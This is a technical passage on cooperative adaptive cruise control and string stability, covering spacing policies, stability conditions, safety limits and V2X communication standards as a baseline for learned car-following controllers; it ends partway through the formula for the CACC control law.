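# Cooperative adaptive cruise control and string stability as a baseline for learned car-following controllers

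## The car-following task

Cooperative adaptive cruise control (CACC) is automatic speed control that lets cars or trucks follow one another closely. It extends adaptive cruise control (ACC), now common in production cars, which keeps a gap to the vehicle ahead using only the follower's own radar or similar sensor. A CACC vehicle also receives radio messages from other vehicles, usually reporting their acceleration. Shladover, Nowakowski and Lu (2014), in *Using Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control (CACC) to Form High-Performance Vehicle Streams*, give two main reasons for wanting CACC: shorter gaps fit more vehicles into a lane, and they save fuel by reducing air resistance. More recently, researchers have trained neural networks for the same job. The older controllers, which engineers design from an explicit model of the vehicle, are the baseline for those networks.

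Following a single car is not hard, but in a line of cars a small disturbance can grow as it passes from vehicle to vehicle. A line is string stable if this does not happen, however long the line. Suppose the first of ten cars brakes at 0.5 m/s², little more than lifting off the accelerator, and each follower brakes 20 per cent harder than the car in front of it. The tenth car then brakes at 2.6 m/s², or about 0.26 g. *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control in Real Traffic Situations* (Milanés, Shladover and colleagues, 2014), which puts the limit of comfort at 0.2 g, reports stronger amplification among four Infiniti cars on a public highway. With the factory ACC switched on, the leader braked at 0.1 g and the fourth car at 0.3 g. The factory system capped its braking commands at 0.28 g, so it could not have made the fourth car brake any harder. When the same cars ran under CACC, at roughly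 half the following distance, the fourth car braked more gently than the leader.

Many times a second, the controller in each follower calculates an acceleration from the gap to the car ahead, the follower's own speed and the relative speed (how fast the gap is opening or closing). The driver still steers. Ge and Orosz (2014), in *Dynamics of connected vehicle systems with delayed acceleration feedback*, write the rule as a sum. One term is the difference between the follower's speed and the speed that suits the current gap; another is the speed difference between the two cars. Each term is multiplied by a constant, called a gain, that sets how strongly the car reacts to it.

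### The desired gap

Before a controller can correct the gap it needs a target, and the rule that supplies the target is the spacing policy. The commonest one is

desired gap = r + hv,

where v is the follower's speed, r is the distance it keeps at a standstill, and h is the time headway in seconds. The gap runs from the follower's front bumper to the rear bumper ahead. If r were zero, h would be the time the follower needs to reach the spot its predecessor occupies now, as *Multi-Objective H∞ Control for String Stability of Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (2021) puts it. The standstill distance is there because hv alone shrinks to nothing as the cars stop. The spacing error is the measured gap minus the desired one, so a positive error means that the follower has dropped too far back.

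Lane capacity follows directly. Each car takes up its own length plus its gap, and a lane at speed v carries v divided by that total every second. For cars 5 m long travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) with r = 2 m:

| Time headway h | Desired gap | Vehicles per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 s | 20 m | 4,320 |
| 1.0 s | 32 m | 2,920 |
| 1.5 s | 47 m | 2,080 |

These are ceilings, since they assume an unbroken line in which nobody changes lane. They still agree fairly well with the traffic simulations that Shladover and colleagues review, where capacity rose from the standard 2,000 vehicles an hour to almost 4,000 once every car had CACC. ACC alone hardly moved it. (Traffic engineers often reserve "headway" for the time from front bumper to front bumper, which includes the length of a car. Control engineers mostly do not, and h here leaves the car's length out.)

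Setting h to zero keeps the gap the same at every speed and allows higher capacity. *Vehicle Platooning and Automated Highways*, a fact sheet from California PATH, the University of California's automated-highway programme, calculates that eight-car platoons at 65 mph, with 6.5 m between cars and 60 m between platoons, would carry about 5,700 vehicles an hour, or 4,300 after a deduction for cars joining and leaving. For town driving, *On Constant Distance Spacing Policies for Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control* (2019) compares a fixed gap of 2.95 m with a headway of 0.87 s calibrated on real driving, which gives a gap of 15 m at 50 km/h. With cars 5.15 m long, the fixed gap allows roughly 6,200 vehicles an hour at that speed, compared with 2,500 for the calibrated headway.

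So why does anyone use a headway? Suppose a follower holds the gap r + hv perfectly. The gap changes at a rate equal to the speed difference, and the desired gap changes at h times the follower's acceleration, so

speed of the car ahead − own speed = h × own acceleration.

The follower's speed therefore drifts towards that of the car ahead over a time of about h, which smooths out abrupt changes. With h = 0, the two speeds must match at every instant, so any imperfection in the follower's response has to affect cars further back. Shladover and colleagues say that fixed-distance following is stable only with radio messages, in particular from the first vehicle in the line. Most CACC systems use a time headway for this reason, according to Massow, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control with Constant Distance Gaps for Retrofitted Legacy Vehicles*. Their own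 controller uses a fixed distance. It holds ordinary production cars less than 3 m apart as they pull away from a traffic light, and each car uses data only from its immediate predecessor. They accept that disturbances will grow, so they limit the length of the platoon.

### How a vehicle responds to a command

The simplest useful model of a car in a line has three quantities: position x, speed v and acceleration a. Position changes at the rate v and speed at the rate a. The third equation says that acceleration follows the commanded value u only gradually:

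da/dt = (u − a)/τ.

The constant τ is the actuator lag. After a sudden command, the car reaches 63 per cent of the requested acceleration in τ seconds and 95 per cent in 3τ. With τ = 0.5 s, a car commanded to brake at 2 m/s² is braking at 1.3 m/s² after 0.5 s and at 1.9 m/s² after 1.5 s.

Most designs split control into two layers, so the car-following controller can output a single number, the desired acceleration, instead of commanding the engine, gearbox and brakes directly. In *Design and Experimental Implementation of Longitudinal Control for a Platoon*, Rajamani, Choi and colleagues (2000) gave each car an upper controller that computes the desired acceleration and a lower one that operates the throttle and brakes to produce it. The upper controller doesn't need to model torque converters or manifold pressure, but it must work despite the remaining lag between desired and actual acceleration.

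The three-equation model is still the usual starting point for theory. *Analysis and experimental validation of decentralized controllers for delayed spacing policies* (Wijnbergen, de Haan and Lefeber, 2025) adds a pure delay to the command, because without it the model does not describe the test vehicles accurately. A lag weakens the car's initial response, whereas a delay prevents any response until it ends. The Infinitis needed separate models for speeding up and for braking, with delays that Milanés and colleagues put at 0.15 s and 0.29 s. Lag and delay together largely determine how short a headway can safely be.

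### Feedback, feedforward and a sine wave

*Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2008) defines feedback as the connection of two or more dynamical systems so that each influences the other. Here the systems are the controller and the car. A spacing error changes the commanded acceleration, the acceleration changes the gap, and the new gap goes back into the controller. The controller can correct for a headwind, a hill or a heavy load without anyone having foreseen it, because each affects the measured gap. However, feedback acts only after an error appears, and it can itself cause oscillations. If the gains are high and the car responds late, the correction arrives when the error has already changed sign.

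Feedforward means acting on a known input before it causes an error. If the follower receives a radio message that the car ahead has begun to brake at 1 m/s², it can brake too, while its radar still shows a normal gap. Feedforward is fast, but its accuracy depends on the message and the model used to act on it, so CACC also keeps the feedback loop running to correct the remaining error.

To see how a line of cars changes a disturbance, suppose the lead car's speed swings between 29 and 31 m/s once every ten seconds. If the followers respond linearly (twice the input gives twice the output), each follower's speed eventually swings once every ten seconds too, and only the size and timing of the swing differ between cars. A follower's speed gain is the size of its swing divided by that of the car ahead. The frequency response is a plot of this gain against the frequency of the swing.

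A follower that holds a gap of r + hv perfectly has a speed gain of 1/√(1 + (hω)²), where ω is 2π divided by the period of the swing. For the ten-second swing and a headway of 1.0 s, the gain is 0.85, and the tenth car's speed swings 22 per cent as much as the first car's. At a headway of 0.6 s, the figure is 55 per cent. If followers keep a fixed distance instead, the tenth car repeats the full swing even with perfect control. Real followers do worse because of lag and delay, and their gain can exceed 1 at some frequencies.

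Sine waves are a useful test for traffic because, as Ge and Orosz explain, any disturbance is a sum of sine waves. In a linear system the responses add up, so a line of vehicles that shrinks every sine wave shrinks every disturbance. The argument weakens once a car reaches the limit of its brakes, because its response is then no longer linear. Ge and Orosz also distinguish shrinking disturbances from plant stability, which means that a follower settles to the speed of the vehicles ahead when they drive steadily. A plant-stable follower can still have a speed gain above 1, and its driver might never notice, since the amplified disturbance affects the cars behind.

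### Cruise control, ACC and CACC

Ordinary cruise control measures only the car's own speed and holds it at a value the driver picks. ACC also measures the distance to the vehicle ahead and the relative speed, using radar, lidar or a camera. It cannot directly measure that vehicle's acceleration, so it has to estimate it from changes in relative speed, which adds noise and further delay.

In a line of ACC cars, these delays add up. Shladover and colleagues assume a total delay of 1.5 s per car for sensing, computation and actuation, so the fourth car responds to the leader 4.5 s late. CACC reduces the delay by using direct vehicle-to-vehicle (V2V) radio messages. A follower can receive its predecessor's braking command within about 0.1 s, before the predecessor's speed has measurably changed. Messages can also carry data that radar cannot supply, such as faults or the limits of another car's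 brakes, and they can come from vehicles further ahead in the line.

The factory ACC in the Infinitis allowed time gaps of 1.1, 1.6 and 2.2 s, while the CACC that Milanés and colleagues installed allowed 0.6, 0.9 and 1.1 s. People driving manually average about 1.4 s, but in a Californian field test they spent 35 per cent of their following time between 0.6 and 1.1 s, the same range as the CACC settings.

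Shladover and colleagues use "platoon" only for groups of vehicles that keep a fixed distance apart under a designated leader, and they call a line of CACC cars a string. But most control theorists call any line of vehicles under automatic following a platoon.

### From automated highways to CACC

A team under Robert Fenton at Ohio State University built a computer-controlled car in 1962 and continued its research on automated highways until federal funding ran out in the early 1980s. The best-known demonstration came in August 1997, when the PATH programme ran eight Buick LeSabres as a platoon on a 7.6-mile stretch of highway in San Diego and gave rides to more than a thousand visitors. Rajamani and colleagues report that the cars cruised at 60 mph with 6.5 m between them, and that the last three stayed within 0.2 m of that spacing for the whole run, including on hills. Following at a fixed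 distance requires data from the lead car, so each car received the speed and acceleration of both the lead car and the car directly ahead.

Japanese carmakers sold laser-based ACC from the mid-1990s, and Mercedes-Benz followed with a radar version in 1999. None of these systems used communication between cars. Research on platoons moved largely to trucks, where fuel savings make platooning worthwhile, in projects such as Europe's CHAUFFEUR and Japan's Energy ITS. Researchers developed CACC for cars by adding radio to ACC. *Cooperative adaptive cruise control* (2010) describes experiments with two equipped cars that produced both string-stable and string-unstable behaviour. In the 2011 Grand Cooperative Driving Challenge in the Netherlands, different European institutions tried to get nine vehicles to drive together, each with its own controller. Unreliable communication was one of their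 main problems.

### Policies and rewards

All the controllers so far have explicit formulas. Reinforcement learning, the most common way to train a neural network for car-following, replaces the formula with a policy, a function with many adjustable parameters that takes the current measurements and returns an acceleration. The designer writes a reward, which scores each moment of driving, and the training algorithm adjusts the parameters by trial and error in simulation until the total score is high. *Macroscopic Characteristics of Mixed Traffic Flow with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Chakraborty and Peruru, 2026) describes a typical policy. It receives the car's speed, the relative speed, the gap and a chosen time gap T, and returns an acceleration between −4 and 2 m/s². The reward subtracts points for a short time to collision, jerky driving and speeding, subtracts 50 for a crash,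 and adds points for fuel economy and for a gap close to S₀ + vT, which is the spacing policy r + hv in different notation. *Analysis and Simulation of Cooperative Buffer Strategies for Traffic Wave Mitigation* (2025) uses the same spacing policy in a reward that penalises departures from the desired gap and from a set speed. The learned controller thus has the same target as the classical one. However, in the set-up that Kumar and colleagues describe, the simulated car reaches its commanded acceleration at once, as if τ were zero, and no term in the reward concerns the vehicle behind.

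## What string stability requires

A follower has plant stability if it settles down behind a steadily driven car. String stability concerns the whole line of cars, and plant stability does not guarantee it. In *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems*, Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux (2025) call plant stability "local stability" and study string stability on an infinite line or on a closed ring of cars with no leader.

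String stability is defined for an infinite line of vehicles, although every real line is finite. *String stability of interconnected systems* (Darbha, 1997) points out that any finite platoon of stable vehicles is trivially string stable, since even a disturbance that grows at every car stays finite. The requirement is meaningful only if a single bound on the disturbance holds for platoons of every length. Without such a bound, some car in a long enough line will need more throttle or braking than it has.

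### An ACC controller worked out

Take a follower that computes its acceleration as

a = k1(gap − r − hv) + k2(v₀ − v),

where v₀ is the speed of the car ahead and k1 and k2 are the gains. This is ACC, since radar and the car's own speedometer supply everything in the formula. Assume that the car delivers the acceleration at once; lag and delay only make matters worse.

In steady driving both brackets are zero. Now let v and v₀ stand for small deviations from the steady speed, and g for the deviation of the gap. The gap changes at the rate of the speed difference, so the two equations of motion are

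dg/dt = v₀ − v

dv/dt = k1(g − hv) + k2(v₀ − v).

Differentiating the second equation and substituting the first removes the gap:

d²v/dt² + (k2 + hk1) dv/dt + k1v = k2 dv₀/dt + k1v₀.

The Laplace transform turns each time derivative into multiplication by a variable s, so the ratio of the follower's speed to its predecessor's speed is

G(s) = (k2s + k1) / (s² + (k2 + hk1)s + k1).

This ratio is the speed transfer function, G(s). Setting s = jω, where j is the square root of −1, gives the response to a sine wave of ω radians per second. Its magnitude, |G(jω)|, is the speed gain.

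Plant stability depends only on the denominator. When the car ahead holds a constant speed, the equation is that of a damped spring, and deviations die out whenever k1 and k2 + hk1 are both positive. Every controller with positive gains is therefore plant stable, even at zero headway.

For string stability the gain must not exceed 1 at any frequency. Its square is

|G(jω)|² = (k1² + k2²ω²) / ((k1 − ω²)² + (k2 + hk1)²ω²),

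and subtracting the numerator from the denominator leaves

ω² [ω² + k1(h²k1 + 2hk2 − 2)].

The gain is at most 1 when this is not negative. At very low frequencies the ω² inside the bracket is negligible, so the rest of the bracket must not be negative either. If it isn't, the bracket stays positive at all higher frequencies too. The line is therefore string stable exactly when

h²k1 + 2hk2 ≥ 2.

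In *Stability Analysis of Nonlinear Connected Vehicle Systems*, Zhang and Orosz (2014) reach the same condition in different symbols. Korbmacher et al. give a form that covers any model, including models of human drivers, in which acceleration depends on the gap, the car's own speed and the speed of the car ahead. The condition is b² − c² ≥ 2a, where a, b and c are the sensitivities of acceleration to those three quantities, respectively.

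Take k1 = 0.5 per second squared and k2 = 0.6 per second. The condition becomes 0.5h² + 1.2h ≥ 2, which requires a headway of at least 1.13 s. Shorter headways give these results:

| Headway h | Peak speed gain | Period of the worst swing | 1 m/s swing after ten followers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 s | 1.31 | 11 s | 15 m/s |
| 0.6 s | 1.13 | 13 s | 3.5 m/s |
| 0.9 s | 1.03 | 18 s | 1.3 m/s |
| 1.13 s | 1.00 | – | at most 1 m/s |

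At 0.6 s, a disturbance to the car's own motion shrinks to a twentieth of its initial size in about seven seconds. The car damps oscillations with periods shorter than about 8.5 s but amplifies slower ones, by up to 13 per cent per car near 0.49 rad/s.

Higher gains allow a shorter headway. With k2 = 1/h, the second term alone equals 2, so the condition holds at any headway, and G(s) reduces to 1/(hs + 1), the response of a car that holds r + hv perfectly. Tordeux, Lebacque and Lassarre (2019), in *Robustness analysis of car-following models for full speed range ACC systems*, call this the constant time gap model and note that ACC systems often use it. They find that when the car has a delay, the headway must exceed twice that delay. The higher gain also makes the car more sensitive to measurement errors. At h = 0.6 s, k2 is 1.67 per second, so an error of 1 m/s in the measured relative speed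 produces a false command of 1.67 m/s².

At h = 0 the condition becomes 0 ≥ 2, which no choice of k1 and k2 can satisfy. *About string stability of a vehicle chain with unidirectional controller* (Farnam and Sarlette, 2018) repeats the short proof that no linear controller can achieve string stability if it uses only the distance to the car ahead. Let T be the ratio of one car's spacing error to its predecessor's. A theorem of Bode's requires the integral of ln|T(jω)|/ω² over all frequencies to be zero or positive. The logarithm is negative where errors shrink and positive where they grow, so a controller that reduces errors at some frequencies must enlarge them at others. This restriction does not apply to a controller with a headway, because the headway brings the car's own speed into the formula. The paper extends the result to cars that also pass messages down the line over imperfect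 radio links, as long as no controller uses its car's own speed.

### Energy and peaks

The condition |G(jω)| ≤ 1 is the usual engineering test, but string stability has several definitions, and a controller can satisfy one and fail another. *String stability of interconnected systems* (Swaroop and Hedrick, 1996) gives the original definition, which covers an infinite chain of linear or nonlinear systems. It requires that if all the deviations start within some bound, they all stay bounded for all time. In the form now common, for any tolerance ε there must be a δ, the same for every platoon length, such that if all the cars start within δ of their equilibrium state, they all stay within ε of it. This allows the first few followers to amplify a disturbance, provided the growth stops.

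Definitions based on gain need a measure of how big a disturbance is. The energy (L2) measure is the square root of the squared deviation integrated over time. The peak (L∞) measure is the largest deviation. For a linear follower, the largest ratio of output energy to input energy is the maximum of |G(jω)|, so h²k1 + 2hk2 ≥ 2 is an energy test. The largest ratio of output peak to input peak is the integral of |g(t)|, where g(t) is the follower's response to a brief kick in the speed of the car ahead. This ratio is never smaller than the energy ratio. Darbha shows that the two are equal if g(t) never changes sign, that is, if the follower responds to the kick without swinging back past its original speed.

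Darbha prefers to judge string stability by peaks, because the largest spacing error is what matters in a platoon. This test requires a longer headway. With k1 = 0.5 and k2 = 0.6, the response keeps its sign only if h is at least 1.63 s, whereas the energy test requires 1.13 s. At 30 m/s the difference is 15 m of road per car. Suppose the car ahead drops abruptly from 30 to 20 m/s. With h = 1.13 s, the follower passes the energy test but dips to 19.75 m/s before it recovers, so its largest deviation from 30 m/s is 2.5 per cent bigger than its predecessor's.

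Korbmacher and co-authors describe an even stricter condition, overdamped string stability, which requires disturbances to die away along the line without oscillating. For this controller, that means h ≥ 1/k2, or 1.67 s.

When the peak gain p is above 1, Darbha suggests either limiting the number of vehicles or making each gap p times as long as the one ahead of it. With a gain of 1.13, the tenth gap would be three times the first. Widening the gaps this way sacrifices the road capacity that platoons are supposed to provide.

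### Disturbances on every car

The disturbances considered so far come only from the car in front. Gusts, slopes and gear changes also affect each car directly, and definitions of string stability differ in how they treat these. *On L∞ string stability of nonlinear bidirectional asymmetric heterogeneous platoon systems* (2018) recounts that Swaroop and Hedrick defined the property for chains without outside disturbances, and that later authors added disturbances, in one well-known version only on the first vehicle.

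Farnam and Sarlette give a weaker and a stronger definition of string stability. The weaker one places a disturbance on one car and requires the error of each other car to stay within a fixed multiple of it, for any length of line. The stronger one allows disturbances on all the cars and limits the total error of the line to a fixed multiple of the total disturbance. A line that passes a disturbance unchanged from each car to the next can meet the weaker definition, since no car's error is larger than that of the car ahead. It fails the stronger one because a thousand cars accumulate a thousand times the squared error of one car, and disturbances from different cars can arrive together.

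An ordinary time-headway controller, which acts on the spacing error and its rate of change, passes the weaker test but fails the stronger one, whatever its headway. It fails because of very slow disturbances. If the leader settles at a new speed, every follower must eventually adopt it, so the speed gain at zero frequency is exactly 1, and a slow enough change travels down the line almost undiminished. Farnam and Sarlette prove that adding an integral term, which builds up for as long as a spacing error persists, lets the controller pass the stronger test. Messages of the kind used in CACC are not enough on their own.

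Energy sums suit linear systems. For nonlinear ones, Besselink and Johansson (2017), in *String stability and a delay-based spacing policy for vehicle platoons*, define disturbance string stability. They require that, at every moment,

largest deviation in the platoon ≤ (a term that depends on the largest initial deviation and fades with time) + (a term that depends on the largest disturbance on any car).

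Both terms must be the same for any number of cars, so that vehicles can join or leave without a new analysis. The bound covers bad starting positions as well as gusts. The definition applies to disturbances up to a stated size. If it holds for disturbances of any size, Besselink and Johansson call the property global.

Checking a whole platoon of arbitrary length sounds hopeless, but their main theorem reduces the task to one vehicle. Suppose that each vehicle's deviation stays below a fading term, plus a fraction γ of its predecessor's largest deviation, plus something due to its own disturbance. If γ is less than 1, the platoon is disturbance string stable. The reason is a geometric series. If every car adds a deviation of at most 1 and passes on 90 per cent of what it receives, the total can never exceed 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which is 10, however many cars there are. At γ = 1 the sum has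 no limit. (Work on neural-network controllers uses a relative of this definition, scalable input-to-state stability.)

### Which signal to measure

The theorem just described needs γ below 1, but the speed gain of a headway controller is 1 at zero frequency, so whether the theorem applies depends on which deviation one measures. Besselink and Johansson give the example of trucks on a hill, where the leader slows on the climb for lack of power. Under a constant headway, the trucks behind slow down at other places on the road, and one of them may have to climb faster than its engine allows to keep its gap. Besselink and Johansson instead propose that each truck pass every point on the road a fixed time after the truck ahead, so that all the trucks drive at the same speed at any given place.

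A perfect follower under this rule copies its predecessor's speed after a delay. Its speed gain is 1 at all frequencies, so a test for shrinking speed swings would show no damping. But slowing for the hill is intended, so Besselink and Johansson judge the platoon by deviations from the speed profile that suits the road. By that measure, their controller achieves disturbance string stability.

If the cars are identical and the controller is linear, the frequency test gives the same result for speed, spacing error and acceleration, because all three pass from one follower to the next through the same G(s). For a sine wave, the amplitude of the acceleration is ω times that of the speed, so the ratio between two cars is the same for both.

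When the cars differ, speed and spacing error no longer give the same result. Suppose the first follower has k2 = 1/h, so that its spacing error is always zero, and the second has other gains that satisfy the string-stability condition. The speed swing shrinks from the leader to the first follower and again to the second, so the line is stable by speed. But the second follower has some spacing error and the first has none, so the ratio of their errors is infinite and the line is unstable by spacing error. That result is absurd, because it penalises the second follower for following a car with no spacing error.

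Even with identical cars, the same manoeuvre can show much more amplification in one signal than in another. Suppose a leader brakes steadily at 1 m/s² from 30 to 20 m/s, and the follower uses the example's gains with a headway of 0.6 s. The follower brakes at up to 1.13 m/s², 13 per cent harder than the leader, but its speed falls to about 19.6 m/s, a drop only 4 per cent larger than the leader's. A road test with slightly noisy speed measurements might miss the amplification, whereas one that compared braking would probably detect it.

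Speed is a sensible signal for most purposes because it is easy to measure, allows drivers to be compared with machines, and describes the stop-and-go waves that other traffic experiences. Spacing error is still the natural signal for a close platoon, where the danger is the gap closing.

### Lines with human drivers

Many human drivers won't shrink every disturbance, so it is pointless to require this of every car in a line that includes them. Zhang and Orosz therefore compare only the first and last vehicles. A line is head-to-tail string stable if, for any sinusoidal variation in the head vehicle's speed, the tail vehicle's speed varies by less, even if some cars in between amplify the variation.

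If each driver reacts only to the car directly ahead, the gains along the line multiply, so a strongly damped car can make up for several weakly damped ones. Tordeux and his co-authors give a condition for mixed lines. For cars with the example's gains, the sum of h²k1 + 2hk2 − 2 over all the cars must be positive. A car at a headway of 0.6 s contributes −1.1 and a car at 2 s contributes +2.4, so one car at 2 s can offset two cars at 0.6 s, but not three.

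Radio links between automated cars improve on this. In *Connected Cruise and Traffic Control for Pairs of Connected Automated Vehicles*, Guo, Orosz and Molnar (2022) put a group of simulated human drivers between two automated cars that respond to each other's speed. Each driver has a delay of 0.8 s and enlarges the worst swing by about 3 per cent, so eight in a row enlarge it by some 27 per cent. With suitable gains, the automated pair can absorb all of this amplification for up to eight drivers. With nine, none of the gains examined give head-to-tail stability, though the pair may still soften the wave.

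A further simulation of a hundred vehicles placed the automated ones at random, in twenty arrangements for each share of automated vehicles. With pairing, the last vehicle's largest speed change was smaller than the first's once 10 per cent of the vehicles were automated. Without radio links, the same result required about 30 per cent.

Head-to-tail stability applies to one particular line of cars. If another driver merges into the line, its stability may change, and the automated cars may lack an accurate count of the drivers between them. Guo and his co-authors recommend gains that work for a range of driver counts, and one of their settings works for four to seven. The definition also leaves out the drivers in the middle. A line can count as stable even if the driver just in front of the tail car has a much rougher ride than the leader.

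### Small disturbances and large ones

The transfer function holds only while the car responds linearly, and the response stops being linear at the limits of acceleration and braking. Tordeux and his co-authors cite the ISO 15622 standard for ACC, which limits braking to 5 m/s² at low speed and 3.5 m/s² at high speed. A controller that clips its commands to such limits no longer has a single set of sensitivities to put into the formula. Tordeux and his co-authors warn that these limits can destabilise a model that is stable in theory, or even cause collisions.

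In the example at h = 0.6 s, a speed swing of 1 m/s at 0.49 rad/s involves accelerations of only about 0.5 m/s², but the formula predicts more than 3.5 m/s² by the sixteenth follower. By the twentieth, it predicts a speed swing of 12 m/s and accelerations of nearly 6 m/s², which the controller is not allowed to command. Beyond that point, the linear calculation still correctly identifies the line as string unstable, but it no longer describes how the cars move.

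The reverse error is more serious, because a line can pass the linear test and still enlarge a big disturbance. Zhang and Orosz study a controller whose desired speed rises with the gap along an S-shaped curve, from zero at 5 m to 30 m/s at 35 m, with the steepest slope in the middle. Their condition for string stability is α + 2β > 2V′, where α weights the difference between desired and actual speed, β weights the relative speed, and V′ is the slope of the curve. Suppose α = 0.6 and β = 0.5, so α + 2β = 1.6. At a gap of 32 m, where the cars travel at about 29 m/s, 2V′ is 0.97 and the line is string stable. At a gap of 20 m, where they travel at 15 m/s, 2V′ is 3.14 and the line is string unstable. The disturbance from light braking at 29 m/s therefore dies out, but a hard stop takes the cars through speeds around 15 m/s, where disturbances grow.

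One remedy is to design for the steepest slope everywhere. Zhang and Orosz show that the resulting requirement, α + 2β > π, is a sufficient condition for the nonlinear controller itself, so it covers large swings as long as the gaps stay between 5 and 35 m. It requires nearly twice the gain of the example just given. Guo et al. also saw the problem in simulation, where some leader motions decayed and others grew along the same line of vehicles. They left this for later work and reported results for only one leader motion.

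### Why a string-stable line can still crash

Suppose two cars travel at 30 m/s with a gap of 20 m, which is what a headway of 0.6 s and a standstill distance of 2 m prescribe. The leader brakes at 8 m/s² and stops after 56.25 m. The follower begins to brake 0.2 s later, having covered 6 m, and can manage only 6 m/s², perhaps because it is heavier or has worn tyres. It needs another 75 m, 81 m in all. To avoid a collision the initial gap would have to be

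81 − 56.25 = 24.75 m.

With 20 m, the follower hits the stationary leader at about 7.5 m/s, or 27 km/h.

Of the 24.75 m, the delay accounts for 6 m and the difference in braking for 18.75 m. The calculation does not include the gains k1 and k2 because the follower is already braking as hard as it can. Faster communication could reduce the total by at most 6 m. An ACC system that stayed within the 3.5 m/s² limit would need 78 m, so the driver or a separate emergency-braking system has to handle such stops.

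The example also shows that the two goals can conflict. String stability requires a follower to brake more gently than the car ahead, but doing so shrinks the gap between them. The gap can absorb this in gentle traffic, but in an emergency, braking this way can lead to a crash.

Korbmacher and his co-authors say that overdamped string stability guarantees collision avoidance in car-following. This holds in the linear model because the gap never falls below the standstill distance as long as the leader doesn't reverse. But the model assumes the car can produce any deceleration the formula commands, which the follower above cannot do.

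Molnar, Orosz and Ames (2023), in *On the Safety of Connected Cruise Control*, treat safety as a separate condition from string stability and plot both on the same chart. Their controller applies a gain A to the difference between desired and actual speed and a gain B to the relative speed. The strictest of their three definitions of safety requires that the gap never fall below 1 m plus the distance travelled in 1.67 s. At A = 0.4 per second, the line of vehicles is string stable for every B from 0.4 upwards, but they can prove safety for speeds up to 15 m/s only when B is between about 0.54 and 0.66. This range narrows towards B = 0.6 as the maximum speed rises. At B = 1, the controller damps disturbances better than string stability requires, but the proof of safety no longer applies.

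If designers can't find gains that satisfy both conditions, Molnar and his co-authors suggest choosing gains for string stability and adding a safety filter. The filter lowers the commanded acceleration whenever the command would break the safety condition. *Safe and Stable Connected Cruise Control for Connected Automated Vehicles* (2024) applies the same two-part design to cars that respond with a lag. Guo and his co-authors use a controller without this protection for their automated pairs. They tuned it until none of their simulated cars collided, and they state that it does not formally guarantee a safe distance.

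## How communication lets vehicles follow more closely

With radar alone, the example controller (k1 = 0.5, k2 = 0.6) needs a headway of 1.13 s to be string stable. CACC can shorten this headway by also using the acceleration of the car ahead, which the follower receives by radio.

### One control cycle

Suppose two cars travel at 30 m/s, correctly spaced, and the front one begins to brake at 1 m/s². It gets this value from its accelerometer or from its controller's braking command, and broadcasts it in its next radio message. At ten messages a second, this adds a delay of up to 0.1 s. The follower must confirm that the message came from the car directly ahead, for instance by comparing the reported position and speed with its radar measurements. It then combines the received acceleration with the gap and relative speed measured by its radar.

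Suppose the front car starts braking at 1 m/s². After 0.1 s, it is only 0.1 m/s slower and the gap is 5 mm shorter. The adaptive cruise control (ACC) law then commands 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.005, or about 0.06 m/s² of braking, which is hard to distinguish from a reaction to radar noise. If the controller also adds half of the acceleration broadcast by the front car, the command is 0.56 m/s², nine times as much. The lower control layer turns this command into brake pressure or engine torque. The follower broadcasts its own acceleration, and the next car repeats the cycle.

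The controller usually recalculates its command more often than messages arrive. Between messages, it holds the last acceleration it received while the radar measurements keep changing.

### Messages and radio standards

In Europe, cars broadcast these data in the Cooperative Awareness Message, which includes position, speed, orientation and longitudinal acceleration and is sent up to ten times a second (Bauder et al., 2023, *Cooperative Awareness Messages*). The latest specification is *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Facilities Layer; Cooperative Awareness Service; Release 2* (2026), from ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body. The American counterpart is the Basic Safety Message. The reported speed and acceleration are usually accurate, but positions have larger errors, so the follower still relies on radar to measure the gap.

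Ten messages a second is the maximum rate. Under the European rules as first standardised, a car sends a message when it has moved 4 m, changed speed by 0.5 m/s or turned by 4 degrees since the last one, and at least once a second. A car travelling steadily at 10 m/s would send only two or three a second, and would not immediately send another when it began to brake gently. That is adequate for a hazard warning but poor for CACC, which benefits from a fast, fixed rate. The standard message also reports the car's current acceleration, so a controller that uses the predecessor's *commanded* acceleration, which comes earlier by the actuator lag, needs an extra field or a separate message.

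Two competing families of radio can carry the messages. Dedicated short-range communications (DSRC) and its European version, ITS-G5, are based on Wi-Fi. Cellular vehicle-to-everything (C-V2X) is based on mobile-phone technology, but in its direct mode cars send messages to one another without a phone network. A car with one kind of radio cannot read messages from the other, so the choice of radio determines which vehicles can cooperate.

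The United States has settled on C-V2X. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) reserved 75 MHz of spectrum for vehicle communications in 1999. In 2020, after DSRC had failed to spread, it opened 45 MHz of this to Wi-Fi and assigned the remaining 30 MHz to C-V2X. The FCC's *Use of the 5.850-5.925 GHz Band* (2024) set the technical rules, which took effect on 11 February 2025. Existing DSRC roadside units may run until 14 December 2026, according to the FCC's *Wireless Telecommunications Bureau and Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Provide Guidance* (2025). This deadline will affect few operators, since the FCC describes DSRC deployment over two decades as "extremely sparse" and counted only 124 active licensees for vehicle communications of any kind.

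Elsewhere, governments are moving towards C-V2X at different speeds. Europe used to support only the DSRC family but is now neutral between the two, according to 范 (2026) in *未来车辆将被强制安装C-V2X*, an article in a Chinese business newspaper. India published a plan in July 2026 to require C-V2X in all motor vehicles, including motorcycles, from October 2028. In China, a draft standard from the same month would require C-V2X in new commercial coaches and trucks 25 months after the standard takes effect, and an unnamed industry source told 范 that work had begun on a broader mandate. South Korea has started to move to the 5G version of C-V2X after slow progress with its road-communication programme, according to 정 (2026) in *지능형 교통체계 혁신 '골든타임'…5G 승부수 삼아야*.

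In the first half of 2026, 4.03 per cent of new passenger cars in China, about 344,000 cars, had C-V2X as standard equipment. If these were spread randomly among new cars, the car directly ahead of an equipped car would also be equipped about one time in 25, and less often once older cars are counted. Most of the uses that 范 describes are warnings, for example of a stopped car or an obscured crossing vehicle, which require only occasional messages, whereas CACC requires a continuous stream of messages from one particular car. CACC is therefore better suited to truck fleets, whose operators can equip every vehicle and decide which ones travel together.

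### Adding the predecessor's acceleration

The simplest CACC law is the ACC law plus one term:

a = k1(gap − r − hv) + k2(v₀ − v) + ka·a₀,

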